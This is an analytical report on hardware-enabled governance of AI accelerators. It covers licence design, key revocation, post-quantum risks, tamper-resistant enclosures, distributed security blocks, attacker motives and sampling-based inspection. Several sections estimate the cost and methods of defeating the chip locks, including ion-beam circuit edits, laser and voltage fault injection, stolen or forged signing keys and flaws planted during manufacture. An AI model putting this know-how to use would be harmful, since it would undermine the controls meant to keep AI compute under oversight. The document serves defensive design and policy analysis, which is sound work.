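Smuggled chips should stop even sooner. In Petrie's design, a chip's allowance of operations starts at zero every time it powers up, so a chip that a smuggler unplugs and ships abroad cannot run again without a new licence. The authority would not need to know that the chip was missing, as long as it knew where each chip was before licensing it.

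However, each valid licence adds to the allowance. An owner who obtained a year's worth of licences in one week could keep the chip powered on and use it for the rest of the year without requesting another. The authority therefore has to limit how many licences it issues to each chip, or the designer has to cap the allowance.

Short licences stop a chip sooner after the authority cuts off its owner, but they also make a network failure more likely to stop legitimate work. Petrie suggests making licences last for days, with satellite links or physical delivery of storage devices as a backup. Suppose a chip earns $1,500 a month after power and hosting, or about $50 a day. Extending licences from one day to seven would let a cut-off owner earn at most $300 more per chip. If an outage left 10,000 chips without valid licences for a day, their legitimate operator would lose $500,000.

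A one-week licence therefore seems reasonable for commercial users. Much longer licences could be dangerous even if the extra earnings were small. DeepSeek's V3 training run took 56 days, so an owner who received a two-month licence just before the authority cut them off could finish a comparable run.

### How much early revocation is worth

Suppose the attacker spends $5,000 to open the chip, and the chip's value depends on a stolen key that the authority can revoke. At the same $1,500 a month, the attacker earns only $4,500 if the authority revokes the key after three months, which is less than the attack cost. If the key keeps working for 24 months, the attacker earns $36,000.

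The next table adds a fixed cost of $50 million and a yield of 0.8, and treats a locked chip as worthless, as in the earlier base case. The margin per chip attempted is then 0.8 × $1,500 × the number of months, minus $5,000.

| Time until revocation | Value of each working chip | Margin per chip attempted | Chips to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | $4,500 | −$1,400 | never |
| 6 months | $9,000 | $2,200 | about 22,700 |
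| 12 months | $18,000 | $9,400 | about 5,300 |
| 24 months | $36,000 | $23,800 | about 2,100 |

Revoking the keys after six months instead of 24 means the attacker must open almost 11 times as many chips to break even. The authority can therefore raise the cost of an attack without making the chip harder to open. Earlier revocation would also lower the price of stolen keys and unlocked chips, since buyers would expect to use them for less time.

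The authority has less time to revoke a more valuable chip. Under the earlier rental assumptions, a B300 earns about $5,125 a month in its first year, after power and hosting. With the same yield and cost per device, the authority would have to revoke it within about 37 days to make the attack unprofitable even before counting the fixed cost. A break that stayed hidden for a year would easily be profitable.

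### Replacing accelerators costs far more

The $93 million that EchoStar spent replacing nine million cards would buy about 1,160 B300s at $80,000 each. Replacing a million B300s would cost $80 billion, not counting installation or lost computing time. Manufacturers would also have to divert production from new customers. A million chips is more than Broadcom's estimated accelerator shipments in the third quarter of 2026.

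A cheaper option would be to put the governance mechanism in a replaceable part. Petrie and Aarne suggest the network interface controller, which connects an accelerator to other machines. At an assumed $2,000 each, replacing a million controllers would cost $2 billion. But they warn that an attacker may find it easier to separate such a part from the accelerator than to remove a mechanism built into the main chip.

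The authority also needs a way to make owners accept the replacement. DirecTV's customers had to install the new card or lose their channels when the company turned off the old signal. A licence authority could likewise stop renewing licences for chips with the old part. This would work on unaltered chips, but an owner who has already disabled the lock has no reason to accept a better one.

In most cases, governments would probably leave the broken generation in use and inspect its owners more often. Those chips would stop being useful for frontier development 2.7 to 3.9 years after the next generation appeared, according to the Epoch AI estimate that Petrie and Aarne cite. That is a long wait for an authority trying to prevent a particular training run, and the old chips would remain useful for less demanding work.

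### When the chip's public key cannot be changed

The chip's built-in public key is harder to revoke than a key that a verifier checks. Petrie proposes fixing it in mask ROM, memory whose contents are part of the circuit layout. This prevents an owner from substituting their own key, and removes the step of programming the key into finished chips, where errors or sabotage could occur.

It also prevents the authority from changing the key. If a thief copies the matching private key, every chip with that public key will accept forged licences for as long as the chip works. Announcing the theft would not help, because the chips have no mechanism for revoking the key.

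Losing the private key would be just as permanent. If an attacker destroyed every copy, no chip could renew its licence and the whole fleet would stop. Petrie recommends keeping encrypted backups in several places, which reduces the risk of loss but gives thieves more targets.

The signature algorithm can fail even if nobody steals the key. Petrie's main design uses the Elliptic Curve Digital Signature Algorithm (ECDSA), which is compact and widely used. A sufficiently large quantum computer could calculate the private key from the public one. A better attack run on an ordinary computer could do the same, and designers would have less warning of it than of a new machine.

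### What the discoveries of late 2026 changed

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published an attack on some forms of lattice cryptography. Lattices are mathematical structures that underlie several post-quantum standards, which are meant to withstand quantum computers. NIST, the US standards agency, had adopted two of these standards, ML-KEM for establishing shared keys and ML-DSA for signatures. An authority that wanted quantum-resistant licences might well choose ML-DSA.

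The attack on lattice cryptography poses little immediate danger. *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by the cryptographers of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), found that it needs a large quantum computer and far more computation than earlier attacks on the NIST standards, which were already impractical. The attack matters because it means larger versions of the systems it targets would gain security against quantum computers more slowly than experts had believed. CIRG expects others to improve the attack but does not know whether those improvements will make the standards easier to break.

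A separate discovery may be more urgent. On 2 December, the US National Security Agency (NSA) warned that AI companies had found weaknesses in some cryptographic systems already in use. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), confirmed the discovery was new and valid. Whitehouse would not identify the algorithms or say whether an attack required a quantum computer, so chip designers cannot tell from the public statements whether ECDSA is affected.

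NIST (2026) said on 3 December that it remained confident in its post-quantum standards after assessing Anthropic's results. It advised organisations to "aggressively accelerate" adoption of them, starting with critical and high-risk systems. It also called on cryptographers to urgently re-evaluate their projections because AI is quickly improving the tools for analysis.

The British advice was similar, though it kept to the existing timetable. *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC* (Woollacott, 2026) reported that organisations should continue migrating as planned. After the NSA's warning, the NCSC called for urgent action in line with those plans. *NCSC Post-Quantum Cryptography Advice* (KBY Technologies, 2026) gives 1 January 2031 as the target for completing the highest-priority work. An accelerator that goes on sale in 2029 could easily still be running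 then.

CIRG and the NCSC also recommend cryptographic agility, the ability to replace an algorithm quickly. NCSC's *Cryptographic agility* (2026) warns that cryptography is developing faster than organisations are used to. A public key fixed in mask ROM lacks this agility, but the obvious remedy, making the key rewritable, could let the owner replace it.

### Keys that last as long as the hardware

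Petrie and Aarne would allow changes only when enough stakeholders named in advance approve them. The stakeholders could also approve changes to the rules for future updates. But the chip must be able to check their approval, and an attacker who can forge that approval can install any key. At least the first set of keys and algorithms therefore has to stay secure until someone updates it.

CIRG recommends hybrids, which combine cryptographic schemes with different mathematical foundations. For a licence, the chip should require a valid signature under every scheme. If any one signature were enough, each added scheme would give attackers another way to forge a licence. Petrie's mix of licence circuits would have much the same effect if each type used a different algorithm, because each circuit controls something the chip needs.

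Petrie also describes a circuit that uses no cryptographic algorithm. It stores 10,000 secret bits, which the authority also knows, and each licence must reveal 50 of them chosen at random. After 100 monthly licences, an eavesdropper would know at most half the bits. To forge a typical new licence, they would have to guess about 25 bits, which gives 2^25, or about 34 million, combinations. If the circuit made them wait one second between guesses, trying them all would take a little over a year. This could keep a lock working for a time after every cryptographic algorithm had failed, but an attacker who read out the stored bits could defeat it immediately.

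**A quorum of signers.** Suppose each of five organisations has a 2% chance per year of having its private key stolen. Over five years, each has about a 9.6% chance of a theft. If a licence needs three of the five signatures, and thefts are independent, attackers have about a 0.8% chance of obtaining enough keys over the same period. The authority could also keep issuing licences if two organisations lost their keys.

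Independence is hard to maintain. *Tamper Resistance* describes banks that divided a master key between managers, who then gave all the parts to a maintenance engineer to save trouble. One dishonest engineer had the managers enter their parts through a laptop. If the five organisations all used the same contractor or software, the risk could be much closer to 9.6% than to 0.8%.

The designer can put all five public keys in the chip or use a threshold signature, in which the organisations hold shares of one private key and together produce a single signature. With a threshold signature, they can replace their shares periodically, so a thief cannot combine one share stolen before a replacement with two stolen afterwards. The chip's public key stays the same, which is a considerable advantage for hardware whose keys nobody can update.

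Giving each batch of chips its own licence key limits the damage from a theft only if the authority stores the keys separately. A thief who finds them all in one place gains as much as if all the chips shared one key.

Batch keys also conflict with Petrie's preference for mask ROM. Chips made with the same masks (the templates that define the circuit) have the same keys, so a new key requires at least one new mask. A manufacturer could avoid the expense of new masks by writing the keys into one-time-programmable memory after production, but would have to guard against the errors and sabotage that mask ROM was meant to prevent.

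## Die size, process node, heat and packaging

The cost estimates so far allow eight hours of laboratory work per accelerator, a figure based on the small security chip that Tarnovsky opened in 2010. An accelerator is far larger, has much finer circuits and gives off about as much heat as an electric kettle. Its size and fine circuits make some attacks harder. The heat is mainly a problem for the defender, because a box sealed against tools also traps heat.

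### How the chips compare

Smartcard makers don't need the newest manufacturing processes. According to *Tamper Resistance*, most smartcards in 2019 used a process node of about 90 nanometres (nm), the smallest was about 65nm, and the three big vendors had announced 40nm products. Infineon then launched the first 28nm smartcard chip, partly because factories were short of capacity at older nodes (Infineon, 2022). Infineon's *TEGRION™ security controllers* describes a family of 28nm payment and identity chips.

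Nvidia's newest accelerator, Rubin, uses a 3nm process. HWCooling's *Nvidia unveils its most powerful GPU yet* says it has two dies (pieces of silicon) of around 800 mm² each, about the largest that chip factories can print. A typical smartcard has one die of at most 25 mm², because a larger one is more likely to break when the card bends. Rubin also draws more power than its predecessors. Petrie and Aarne give a figure of up to 1,200 watts for the B200, while Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance to ward hyperscalers off AMD Instinct* gives 2,300 watts for Rubin, including a late increase of 500 watts.

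| | Smartcard chip | Nvidia Rubin |
|---|---|---|
| Process node | 28nm to 90nm | 3nm |
| Silicon area | Up to 25 mm² | About 1,600 mm² |
| Transistors | About 400,000, not counting memory | 336 billion |
| Memory | A small amount on the same die | Up to 288 gigabytes, in stacks of 12 dies |
| Power | Under a watt | Reportedly 2,300 watts |

The Rubin transistor and memory figures come from Nvidia. The smartcard figure converts Anderson's 100,000 gates at four transistors per gate.

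### Which attacks get harder on a smaller node

Editing a circuit gets harder as its features shrink. *Tamper Resistance* says a focused ion beam (FIB) can cut at a resolution below 10nm and deposit new material with a precision of a few tens of nanometres, which is ample for a 90nm smartcard. Petrie argues that on nodes below 7nm the features are too small for the most common FIB machines, which use gallium ions.

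A small process node protects a chip less than its name implies, because the wires on a 3nm chip are considerably wider than 3nm, especially in the upper layers. If a designer sends the signal that permits computation through one wide wire, the small transistors underneath give little protection. Chip companies also use focused ion beams (FIBs) to test their own products, so toolmakers have a commercial reason to keep up with new nodes. Anderson wrote in 2019 that the test-equipment industry was aiming to support 9nm, while security chips were mostly still made at about 100nm. Smartcards have therefore fallen well behind the tools. Accelerators are probably still ahead of most of the tools, but that lead may not last for the life of a chip.

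Lasers also lose precision on denser chips. An attacker can shine a laser on a transistor to make it misbehave for a moment, and researchers have done this on 28nm chips even though the spot is about a micron (1,000nm) wide. Rubin averages about 210 transistors per square micron, so the same spot would hit well over a hundred of them. The laser could still target a whole circuit, because a security block of 40,000 transistors would be about 14 microns across at that density.

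Other attacks don't depend on feature size. A voltage disturbance enters through the power supply, and a firmware flaw is the same at any node. Smaller features can even help the attacker. Anderson reports that as features have shrunk, memory chips seem to retain traces of their contents for longer after losing power, and that this varies unpredictably within a single product line.

Imaging has improved considerably. In 2016, Franck Courbon, Sergei Skorobogatov and Chris Woods showed how to read a security chip's stored data directly with an electron microscope, although each bit is stored as only a few hundred electrons. Anderson says the method can recover the 256K of memory in a typical smartcard with perhaps half a dozen wrong bits. Ansari says states with failure-analysis laboratories can reverse engineer the whole design of a larger chip.

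Petrie's plan assumes that auditors can image an accelerator. To catch backdoors added during manufacturing, they would take apart a sample of finished chips and compare them with the approved design. If auditors can do this on the newest node, a hostile state probably can too, so it would be unwise to rely on the layout staying secret.

### Finding the circuit that matters

An accelerator's size protects it only if the attacker has to understand most of the chip. At the 30 cents per gate that Chinese laboratories charged, reverse engineering all of Rubin would cost about $25 billion. One of Petrie's security blocks, at about 10,000 gates, would cost $3,000. The price per gate is surely different at 3nm, and much of Rubin is repetitive memory, but the attacker needs to understand only the security block.

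*Tamper Resistance* says designers can hide security logic among the billions of transistors on a large chip, while the same logic on a small chip would need a shield and a disguised layout. Sony did this with the PlayStation 2 in 2000 by putting the circuit that recognised genuine accessories inside the graphics chip. Rival accessory makers needed several years and millions of dollars to catch up.

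However, transistors emit a little infrared light as they switch, so a sensitive detector can show which part of a chip is doing cryptography. Skorobogatov read the keys from an Actel chip with a detector sold to amateur astronomers, after raising the chip's voltage to make it emit more light. Anderson, who had advised Actel on that chip's defences, called the result embarrassing. He says attackers now use this light to decide where to aim on chips that are too big to reverse engineer.

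Current accelerators also have obvious targets for an attacker. Petrie and Aarne report that each Nvidia GPU contains 10 to 40 small processors for management and security, and that some of them power a system processor with access to everything in the GPU. An attacker who controlled that processor would not need to attack the circuits that do the computing.

The target may not be on the 3nm die. If governance functions sit in a replaceable network controller, as Petrie and Aarne suggest, or in a plug-in management module, their chips may come from older nodes, and attacking them would be closer to attacking a smartcard. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) raises a similar concern about the connections inside the accelerator's package, where separate dies for computing and memory sit on a shared base. It suggests pairing the components, so that each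 checks the others' identities and stops working if one has been swapped.

### Thousands of security blocks

Petrie's design scatters up to 10,000 security blocks across the accelerator, so an attacker has no single target. Each block checks its own licence and also carries out a simple operation the chip needs, such as adding numbers or directing data left or right. The transistors for that operation sit beside the security logic, so a slightly misplaced edit can ruin the chip.

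Petrie says an attacker would have to disable most of the blocks. If this took 5,000 edits at ten minutes each, on a machine that rents for $100 an hour, each chip would take 833 hours and cost about $83,000. These totals are the same as in the earlier example of 10,000 edits at five minutes each. In 333 days, ten machines could open 10,000 chips if each took eight hours, but only about 96 if each took 833 hours.

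The share of chips that survive depends heavily on how reliable each edit is. The next table assumes that one failed edit ruins the chip, that a locked chip is worth $80,000, and that an unlocked one sells for $425,000, the top black-market price for a B300.

| Success rate per edit | Edits per chip | Chips that survive | Machine time per chip | Margin per chip attempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 5,000 | 0.7% | $83,000 | −$160,000 |
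| 99.99% | 5,000 | 61% | $83,000 | $94,000 |
| 99.99% | 10,000 | 37% | $167,000 | −$90,000 |

At this price, the attack makes money only if fewer than about one edit in 5,200 fails. At the B300's rental value of $117,000, it loses money in all three cases. The last row covers Petrie's suggestion to build redundancy into each block so that a single edit is not enough. If every block took two edits, the attack would lose money even if 99.99% of edits succeeded.

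Petrie's main adversary is a clandestine project with $1 billion, and the goal is to stop it from using 10,000 or more chips. If the project spent $50 million on developing the attack and the rest on accelerators and machine time, it could attempt about 5,800 chips. It would get about 3,500 working chips if each edit had a 99.99% chance of success, or about 39 if each had a 99.9% chance. The design would meet its goal in both cases, provided the attacker found no cheaper method than editing the blocks one at a time.

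An attacker could spend less by unlocking only part of each chip. If a tenth of the accelerator could work by itself, 500 edits would be enough. If each edit had a 99.9% chance of success, 61% of the chips would survive, for $8,300 in machine time each. A tenth of a B300's computing power would not justify risking an $80,000 chip, but it might be worth having from smuggled chips that nobody will license. Designers could prevent this by making each region of the chip depend on blocks in the others.

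An attacker could also disturb the chip's voltage, which would affect every block at once. Petrie replies that such attacks are unreliable, that blocks can make their checks at random times, and that a detector in each block could reset its allowance after a disturbance. The detectors matter because, without the resets, an attack that fooled 1% of the remaining blocks on each attempt would unlock half of them after 69 attempts.

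Ansari objects, based on experience with smartcards and payment terminals, that the blocks lack room for such defences. He says the budget of 40,000 transistors per block "appears tight", and expects the defences to take area, power and design effort that the proposal leaves out.

I find the objection more convincing for design effort than for area.

Even with four times as many transistors each, the blocks would make up only 2% of an H100 and 0.5% of Rubin. Blocks that use a public key hold no secret that power measurements could reveal, so they can omit some of those defences, but Petrie's alternative blocks store secrets and would need them.

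Operating so many blocks would also take work, because each one generates its own random number and needs its own licence. Daily licences for ten million accelerators with 10,000 blocks each would require about 1.16 million signatures a second, 10,000 times the earlier figure for one licence per chip. Each chip would output about 160 kilobytes of random numbers per round. Petrie acknowledges that even 10 kilobytes of output could worry operators who keep their data centres disconnected to prevent leaks.

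Ansari classes embedded off-switches as plausible but lacking a working prototype. Petrie says thousands of blocks could complicate the chip's physical design, and that the leading accelerator companies would have to do much of the work. The success rate per edit remains a guess until someone builds such a chip and attacks it.

### Sealed enclosures

An enclosure protects a chip by detecting tools before they reach it. In 1995 the chipmaker STM gave smartcards a very thin version, a sensor line that zigzags across the top of the chip. If the chip detects a break in the line, it overwrites its keys. But a smartcard has no battery, so the sensor works only while the card is in a reader. Anderson says it is straightforward to get past such a shield with a focused ion beam (FIB) when the power is off.

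Bank security modules have batteries and much thicker walls. The IBM 4758's membrane was a plastic sheet with four overlapping conductive patterns, set in a chemically similar material to make the conductors hard to find. The module also had metal shielding and alarms for temperature and radiation. Cheaper designs have been weaker, and Anderson says a Swiss army knife is sometimes enough to defeat a module certified to FIPS 140 level 3.

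In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne counted four devices on sale from IBM and Private Machines with the top rating, level 4. They knew of no public break of any of them. Anderson gives a price of $2,000 for the 4765, the successor to the 4758. That is within the $4,000 allowed by a 5% security budget for a B300, so cost alone does not rule out this level of protection.

An accelerator needs a more drastic response to tampering than a bank module does. The module erases its keys and is then useless to a thief. A chip that only checks licences with a public key has no secret to erase, so the enclosure has to disable the chip itself. Petrie and Aarne describe three ways to do this:

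- Charged capacitors could send a damaging voltage through critical parts. This could be added to existing designs.
- Antifuses, tiny links that a high voltage permanently connects, could alter the circuit in thousands or millions of places. They would have to be part of the chip from the start.
- A reactive material on the chip's surface could burn out critical components. This is the most experimental option.

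If false alarms caused 0.1% of a fleet of ten million accelerators to destroy themselves each year, replacing them at $80,000 each would cost $800 million. False alarms are a particular risk during transport. Anderson notes that aircraft holds can get as cold as −40°C, and that his group bought security modules on eBay that arrived dead.

The sensors also need power while the accelerator is in a warehouse or on a ship. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* suggests a continuous supply, or an enclosure whose physical properties generate a key. Cutting into such an enclosure changes those properties, which destroys the key even if there is no battery. Petrie and Aarne note that generating the key may take seconds, which is too slow to stop some attacks. The enclosure also protects the accelerator only if the accelerator needs something that only this key can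 decrypt, such as its firmware. An attacker who obtained one decrypted copy, perhaps from an employee of the manufacturer, could use it on every opened chip.

### Getting the heat out

A bank module can sit inside a block of plastic because it produces little heat. An accelerator cannot. If heat spreads evenly, the temperature difference across a layer is

Δ*T* = *Pt*/(*kA*),

where *P* is the power, *t* the layer's thickness, *k* its thermal conductivity and *A* its area. Suppose a sensing layer 0.1 mm thick covers Rubin's 1,600 mm² of silicon. Ordinary plastic has a conductivity of about 0.2 watts per metre per degree, so at 2,300 watts the difference would be about 720°C, and the chip would fail long before reaching it. With a material that conducts 50 times better, the difference would be about 14°C. A sensing layer between the chip and its cooler is therefore possible, but not one made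 like the 4758's.

The cooler can instead go inside the enclosure, but then the coolant or its heat has to cross the wall. Petrie and Aarne suggest passing air through a metal-coated foam that blocks any straight path for tools, and using radio signals to detect changes in the foam's shape. For liquid cooling, they suggest a closed loop inside the enclosure that gives up its heat at the wall. A rack of 72 Rubins would produce about 166 kilowatts of heat, enough to warm four litres of water by 10°C every second.

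Cooling designs also change quickly. Lee (2026), in *Nvidia's Rubin Ultra cooling*, contrasts channels 0.1 mm wide with vapour chambers for Rubin's successor, and says Nvidia's yearly generations are making cooling steadily more demanding. A sensing layer in the heat path might need a new design and new tests against attackers every year, whereas smartcard and bank-module makers have had decades to improve designs that changed slowly.

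### Sealing a chip, a tray or a rack

Repairs limit how much hardware one enclosure can hold. Meta recorded 466 interruptions in 54 days while training Llama 3 on about 16,000 H100s in 2024. Many interruptions need only a restart. If one in four led to the replacement of an accelerator, Meta would have replaced about 117 in those 54 days, a rate of roughly 5% of the accelerators per year.

The next table applies that rate to three sizes of enclosure. It assumes that a tray holds four accelerators, a rack holds 72, and opening any enclosure without triggering its tamper response costs $100,000.

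| Sealed unit | Chance of a failed accelerator within a year | Attack cost per accelerator | Connections that cross the seal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | 5% | $100,000 | All links to other chips |
| Tray | 19% | $25,000 | Links between trays and to the network |
| Rack | 98% | $1,400 | The data centre's network |

Almost every sealed rack would need attention within a year. Petrie and Aarne suggest installing spare accelerators so that nobody has to open the rack. An operator would need to start with about 89 accelerators to have 72 still working after four years. The 17 spares would add 24% to the cost of the accelerators, which is more than the highest increase Petrie and Aarne thought developers would tolerate.

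Sealing each chip gives the best protection per accelerator, but data leaving the chip then has to be encrypted. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting an H100's fast links to other GPUs would use about 3% of its computing power without dedicated circuits. Rubin's links carry four times as much data, but Nvidia says Rubin's confidential computing is designed to protect data in transit, so dedicated hardware may already do much of the encryption. Encrypting traffic to the accelerator's memory would use about 11% of an H100's computing power, which is a good reason to put the memory inside the seal.

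Trays may be the most practical unit to seal in a first version. Nvidia's Vera Rubin racks already use cable-free trays, and an operator could replace a sealed tray and return it to a trusted workshop, but a failure would take four accelerators out of service instead of one. Petrie and Aarne would combine a larger enclosure with protection on the chip, since the enclosure makes it harder to reach the chip's protection with tools.

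An owner who wants the protection can seal a much larger space. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), which covers facilities that house valuable models, calls for shielded racks, controlled entrances and accelerators that protect a model even under physical attack. Technicians can then open a rack under supervision. This is suited to protecting model weights, but it does little to enforce an operating licence if the owner also employs the guards.

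*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2025) lists anti-tamper hardware among its unsolved problems. Level 4 modules have strong enclosures, but they are small, run cool and rarely need repair. Engineers still have to provide that protection for accelerators, which give off kilowatts of heat, need fast links and are regularly replaced.

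## Attackers' motives and the risk of being caught

Smartcards were weak for years before anyone attacked them seriously. Whether someone breaks a chip depends on how hard it is to open, who wants what it protects, and what they would lose if caught.

### Who attacked smartcards, and why

In 1986 a smartcard salesman told Ross Anderson, then working for a bank, that the cards were secure because the machinery to make them cost $20 million. According to *Tamper Resistance*, manufacturers really relied on the small size of the chips, their obscure design and the scarcity of chip-testing tools. That was enough while the cards were used only as SIMs, which had "no capable motivated opponents". Satellite television created such opponents in 1993, when encryption cut off viewers who had no legal way to subscribe. Anderson and Kuhn soon warned in *Tamper Resistance – a Cautionary Note* that "smartcards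 are broken routinely".

Attackers began targeting SIMs later, as phones became more useful to spies and thieves. In 2019, state attackers were using malicious text messages to put malware on people's SIMs and track their location.

The people who attacked smartcards and similar chips had varied reasons, and many of them ran little legal risk.

| Attacker | Motive | Legal risk |
|---|---|---|
| Pay-TV pirates | Money from cloned cards | Little in Ireland at first, or in Canada until 2002; legal action elsewhere |
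| Students | Programmes they could not buy, and the challenge | Probably small unless they sold cards |
| Commercial reverse-engineering laboratories | Fees from chip makers, accessory makers and some pirates | Small for patent and compatibility work; pay-TV operators sued Canadian laboratories at least twice |
| Makers of rival printer cartridges | Access to a closed market | Small, since the work was lawful |
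| Academics | Reputation and better knowledge of attacks | Probably small if they warned the manufacturer first |
| Evaluators | Fees for testing a product | None, since the manufacturer hired them |

These motives affect how much a chip's record is worth as evidence of its security. A pirate earns nothing until the chip is broken, while an evaluator gets paid either way, and Anderson says a sensible manufacturer picks the least demanding laboratory. A chip that pirates have attacked for years without success has therefore passed a harder test than one that only evaluators have examined. The lack of known attacks on operating licences in AI accelerators is not reassuring either. Attackers have little reason to break such licences until they are in wide use, just as they had little reason to attack SIMs before satellite television.

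The record also contains little evidence about states. Almost none of the actual attacks on smartcards used inside information, and most began with a card bought in a shop. A state could have the design files as well.

Anderson credits much of the fall in pay-TV losses to legal action against pirates and to better coordination between lawyers and engineers. But some reverse-engineering laboratories are now in China, where foreign companies find it harder to use the courts. An American chip maker would also find it harder to take legal action against a Chinese laboratory that unlocked its accelerators.

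### The owner as adversary

Most work on chip security has tried to protect users from other people. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* points out that when a chip enforces rules on its user, its designers have to treat that user as a possible attacker. Pay-TV companies and printer makers were already in this position, with business models that, in Anderson's words, "make their customers the enemy".

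An attacker who owns the accelerator can buy samples openly, keep a chip in a laboratory for months and control its power supply and temperature. However, a large AI company has more to lose than a pirate if it is caught, because it needs the manufacturer to sell it the next generation of chips. Its employees might also report it.

Someone who buys smuggled accelerators has less reason to worry about being caught. Petrie notes that economic pressures and strategic interests often put accelerators in places with limited oversight, where they are vulnerable to theft and unauthorised use.

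Three groups of researchers have classified the attackers that a governed accelerator might face. CNAS sorts them by how much they will spend and how much they mind being discovered. In a minimally adversarial setting, attackers spend little and are very averse to discovery. In a covertly adversarial setting, they will spend substantial sums but want to stay hidden. In an openly adversarial setting, they will spend very large sums and do not care whether they are discovered.

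Petrie and Aarne start from the purpose of the rule, and Ansari from the attacker's resources. The categories line up roughly as follows.

| Attacker | CNAS | Petrie and Aarne | Ansari |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company evading a domestic rule | Minimally or covertly adversarial | Domestic oversight: a few trusted employees | Commercial actor, mainly using flaws in firmware and licence checks |
| Thief after model weights | Depends on the thief | Protecting AI systems: an outsider or rogue employee who may need only one chip | Any tier |
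| State secretly breaking a treaty | Covertly adversarial | Treaty verification: possibly hundreds of specialists | Nation state with a failure-analysis laboratory |
| State openly breaking a treaty | Openly adversarial | Treaty enforcement: possibly thousands of experts | Nation state, with no separate tier |

All three treat security as a matter of degree. Companies that want to stay in business are easier to defend against, and a chip can deter them without being unbreakable. All three also agree that a chip that shows evidence of tampering can deter an attacker who needs to stay hidden.

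They differ most over the last row. Ansari's standard for states is that an attack should leave evidence, which works only if the state minds being caught.

None of the three deals well with a reseller who unlocks smuggled accelerators in a country that tolerates the trade. On CNAS's scale, attackers who don't mind discovery also have very large budgets. Ansari includes well-resourced groups in permissive jurisdictions, but he would deter them by making an attack cost more than compliance. Compliance is not an option for a smuggler's customer if export controls forbid the sale.

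### What a state can do that a pirate cannot

A state can continue an attack that loses money. Suppose each locked accelerator costs $80,000, each attempt costs another $5,000 and only one attempt in ten succeeds. Each working chip then costs $850,000, twice the top black-market price for a B300, so no reseller would bother. A state that badly wanted 10,000 chips could still pay the $8.5 billion. It could also find a flaw and keep it secret, to use when it leaves the treaty.

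A state may prefer to build in a weakness rather than attack finished chips. Petrie and Aarne warn that countries subject to a treaty may help to design or manufacture the hardware that enforces it. Such a country could, for example, push for an enclosure design that a particular kind of laser can defeat.

States have compromised security products before. *Tamper Resistance* describes how the NSA got a random number generator with a backdoor into a federal standard. According to Edward Snowden, the agency paid the security company RSA $10 million to use the generator in its products. That is a fifth of the $50 million assumed here for developing a physical attack, and the flaw reached every customer who used the generator. Petrie's licence circuits also depend on random numbers, so a comparable flaw could defeat them across a whole fleet.

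Attackers can also bypass physical protection by paying insiders. Members of the Walker family sold US Navy keys to the Russians for more than 20 years, and no enclosure would have stopped them. An operating licence has the same weakness if someone at the licensing authority is willing to sell signatures.

Inspectors may be unable to find a flaw planted during manufacture. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a post on the LessWrong forum, cites an experiment in which researchers sabotaged a chip by changing its dopants, the impurities that give silicon its electrical properties. They added no gates and left the layout alone, so the change was nearly impossible to see even with an electron microscope. Petrie's plan to compare sampled accelerators with the approved design would probably miss such a change. The post adds that arms-control researchers have spent three decades trying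 to build electronics that rival states could both trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

Petrie and Aarne mention the risk of hidden faults that disrupt AI development, much as the Stuxnet malware damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges. The countries that design and make accelerators have the best opportunity for such sabotage, so an importing country has its own reason to distrust a governed chip.

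### Why secrecy makes an attack harder

An attacker who has to stay hidden can fail only once. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, applies a model by the cryptographers Yonatan Aumann and Yehuda Lindell. Cheating does not pay if

*pC* > *G*,

where *p* is the chance of detection, *C* is what the cheater loses if detected, and *G* is the expected gain. The defender does not have to stop every attempt, because a large enough penalty can make up for an imperfect chance of detection.

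Pay-TV operators could make little use of this, because a pirate in Dublin sold cards openly and lawfully, so *C* was close to zero. For an AI company that depends on one supplier and operates under one government, *C* could be the loss of its whole business.

Secrecy also limits how many people can help. In the earlier example, opening 10,000 accelerators took about 40 full-time operators. If each had a 2% chance of reporting the work within a year, there would be a 55% chance that at least one did. With five people, it would be about 10%. Petrie and Aarne therefore expect companies to involve only a few trusted employees and to favour firmware flaws that they can later pass off as accidents.

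Whistleblowers are not a dependable safeguard. Petrie and Aarne point to Volkswagen, where dozens of employees were involved in modifying cars to cheat emissions tests. That deception lasted for years. States have more practice at keeping secrets, and Petrie and Aarne think a state could run a covert operation with hundreds of specialists.

Cankaya points out that a state could also build a copy of the monitoring system, try attacks on it in private, and use only those that worked reliably. The real attack would still have to get past every layer of defence at once, but inspectors could not assume it was the state's first attempt.

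### Inspecting a sample

Nobody can regularly inspect bank cards or SIMs, because billions are in people's pockets and an attacker can buy one and never give it back. The accelerators used for frontier AI are much easier to find. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* says only a handful of developers work at the frontier, typically with large clusters that can exceed 100,000 H100s. If the world's roughly ten million accelerators were all in sites of that size, there would be 100 sites. The real number is higher because many chips are in smaller data centres, but inspectors could plausibly cover the largest ones.

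They would not need to examine every chip. With

- *N* the number of accelerators at the site,
- *K* the number that the owner has altered,
- *m* the number that inspectors pick at random, and
- *d* the chance that they recognise an altered chip when they examine it,

the chance of catching at least one altered chip is

1 − (1 − *dK*/*N*)^*m*.

The formula treats each pick as independent, which is accurate enough when inspectors examine a small share of the chips. The next table applies it to a site with 100,000 accelerators.

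| Altered chips | Chance of recognising one | Chips inspected | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100% | 300 | 95% |
| 1,000 | 50% | 300 | 78% |
| 100 | 100% | 300 | 26% |
| 100 | 100% | 1,200 | 70% |
| 1 | 100% | 300 | 0.3% |

Large violations are easy to catch. If an owner altered 2,048 chips, the number DeepSeek used to train V3, inspecting 300 of the owner's chips would have a 99.8% chance of exposing the tampering. The chance would still be 95% if inspectors recognised only half of the altered chips they saw.

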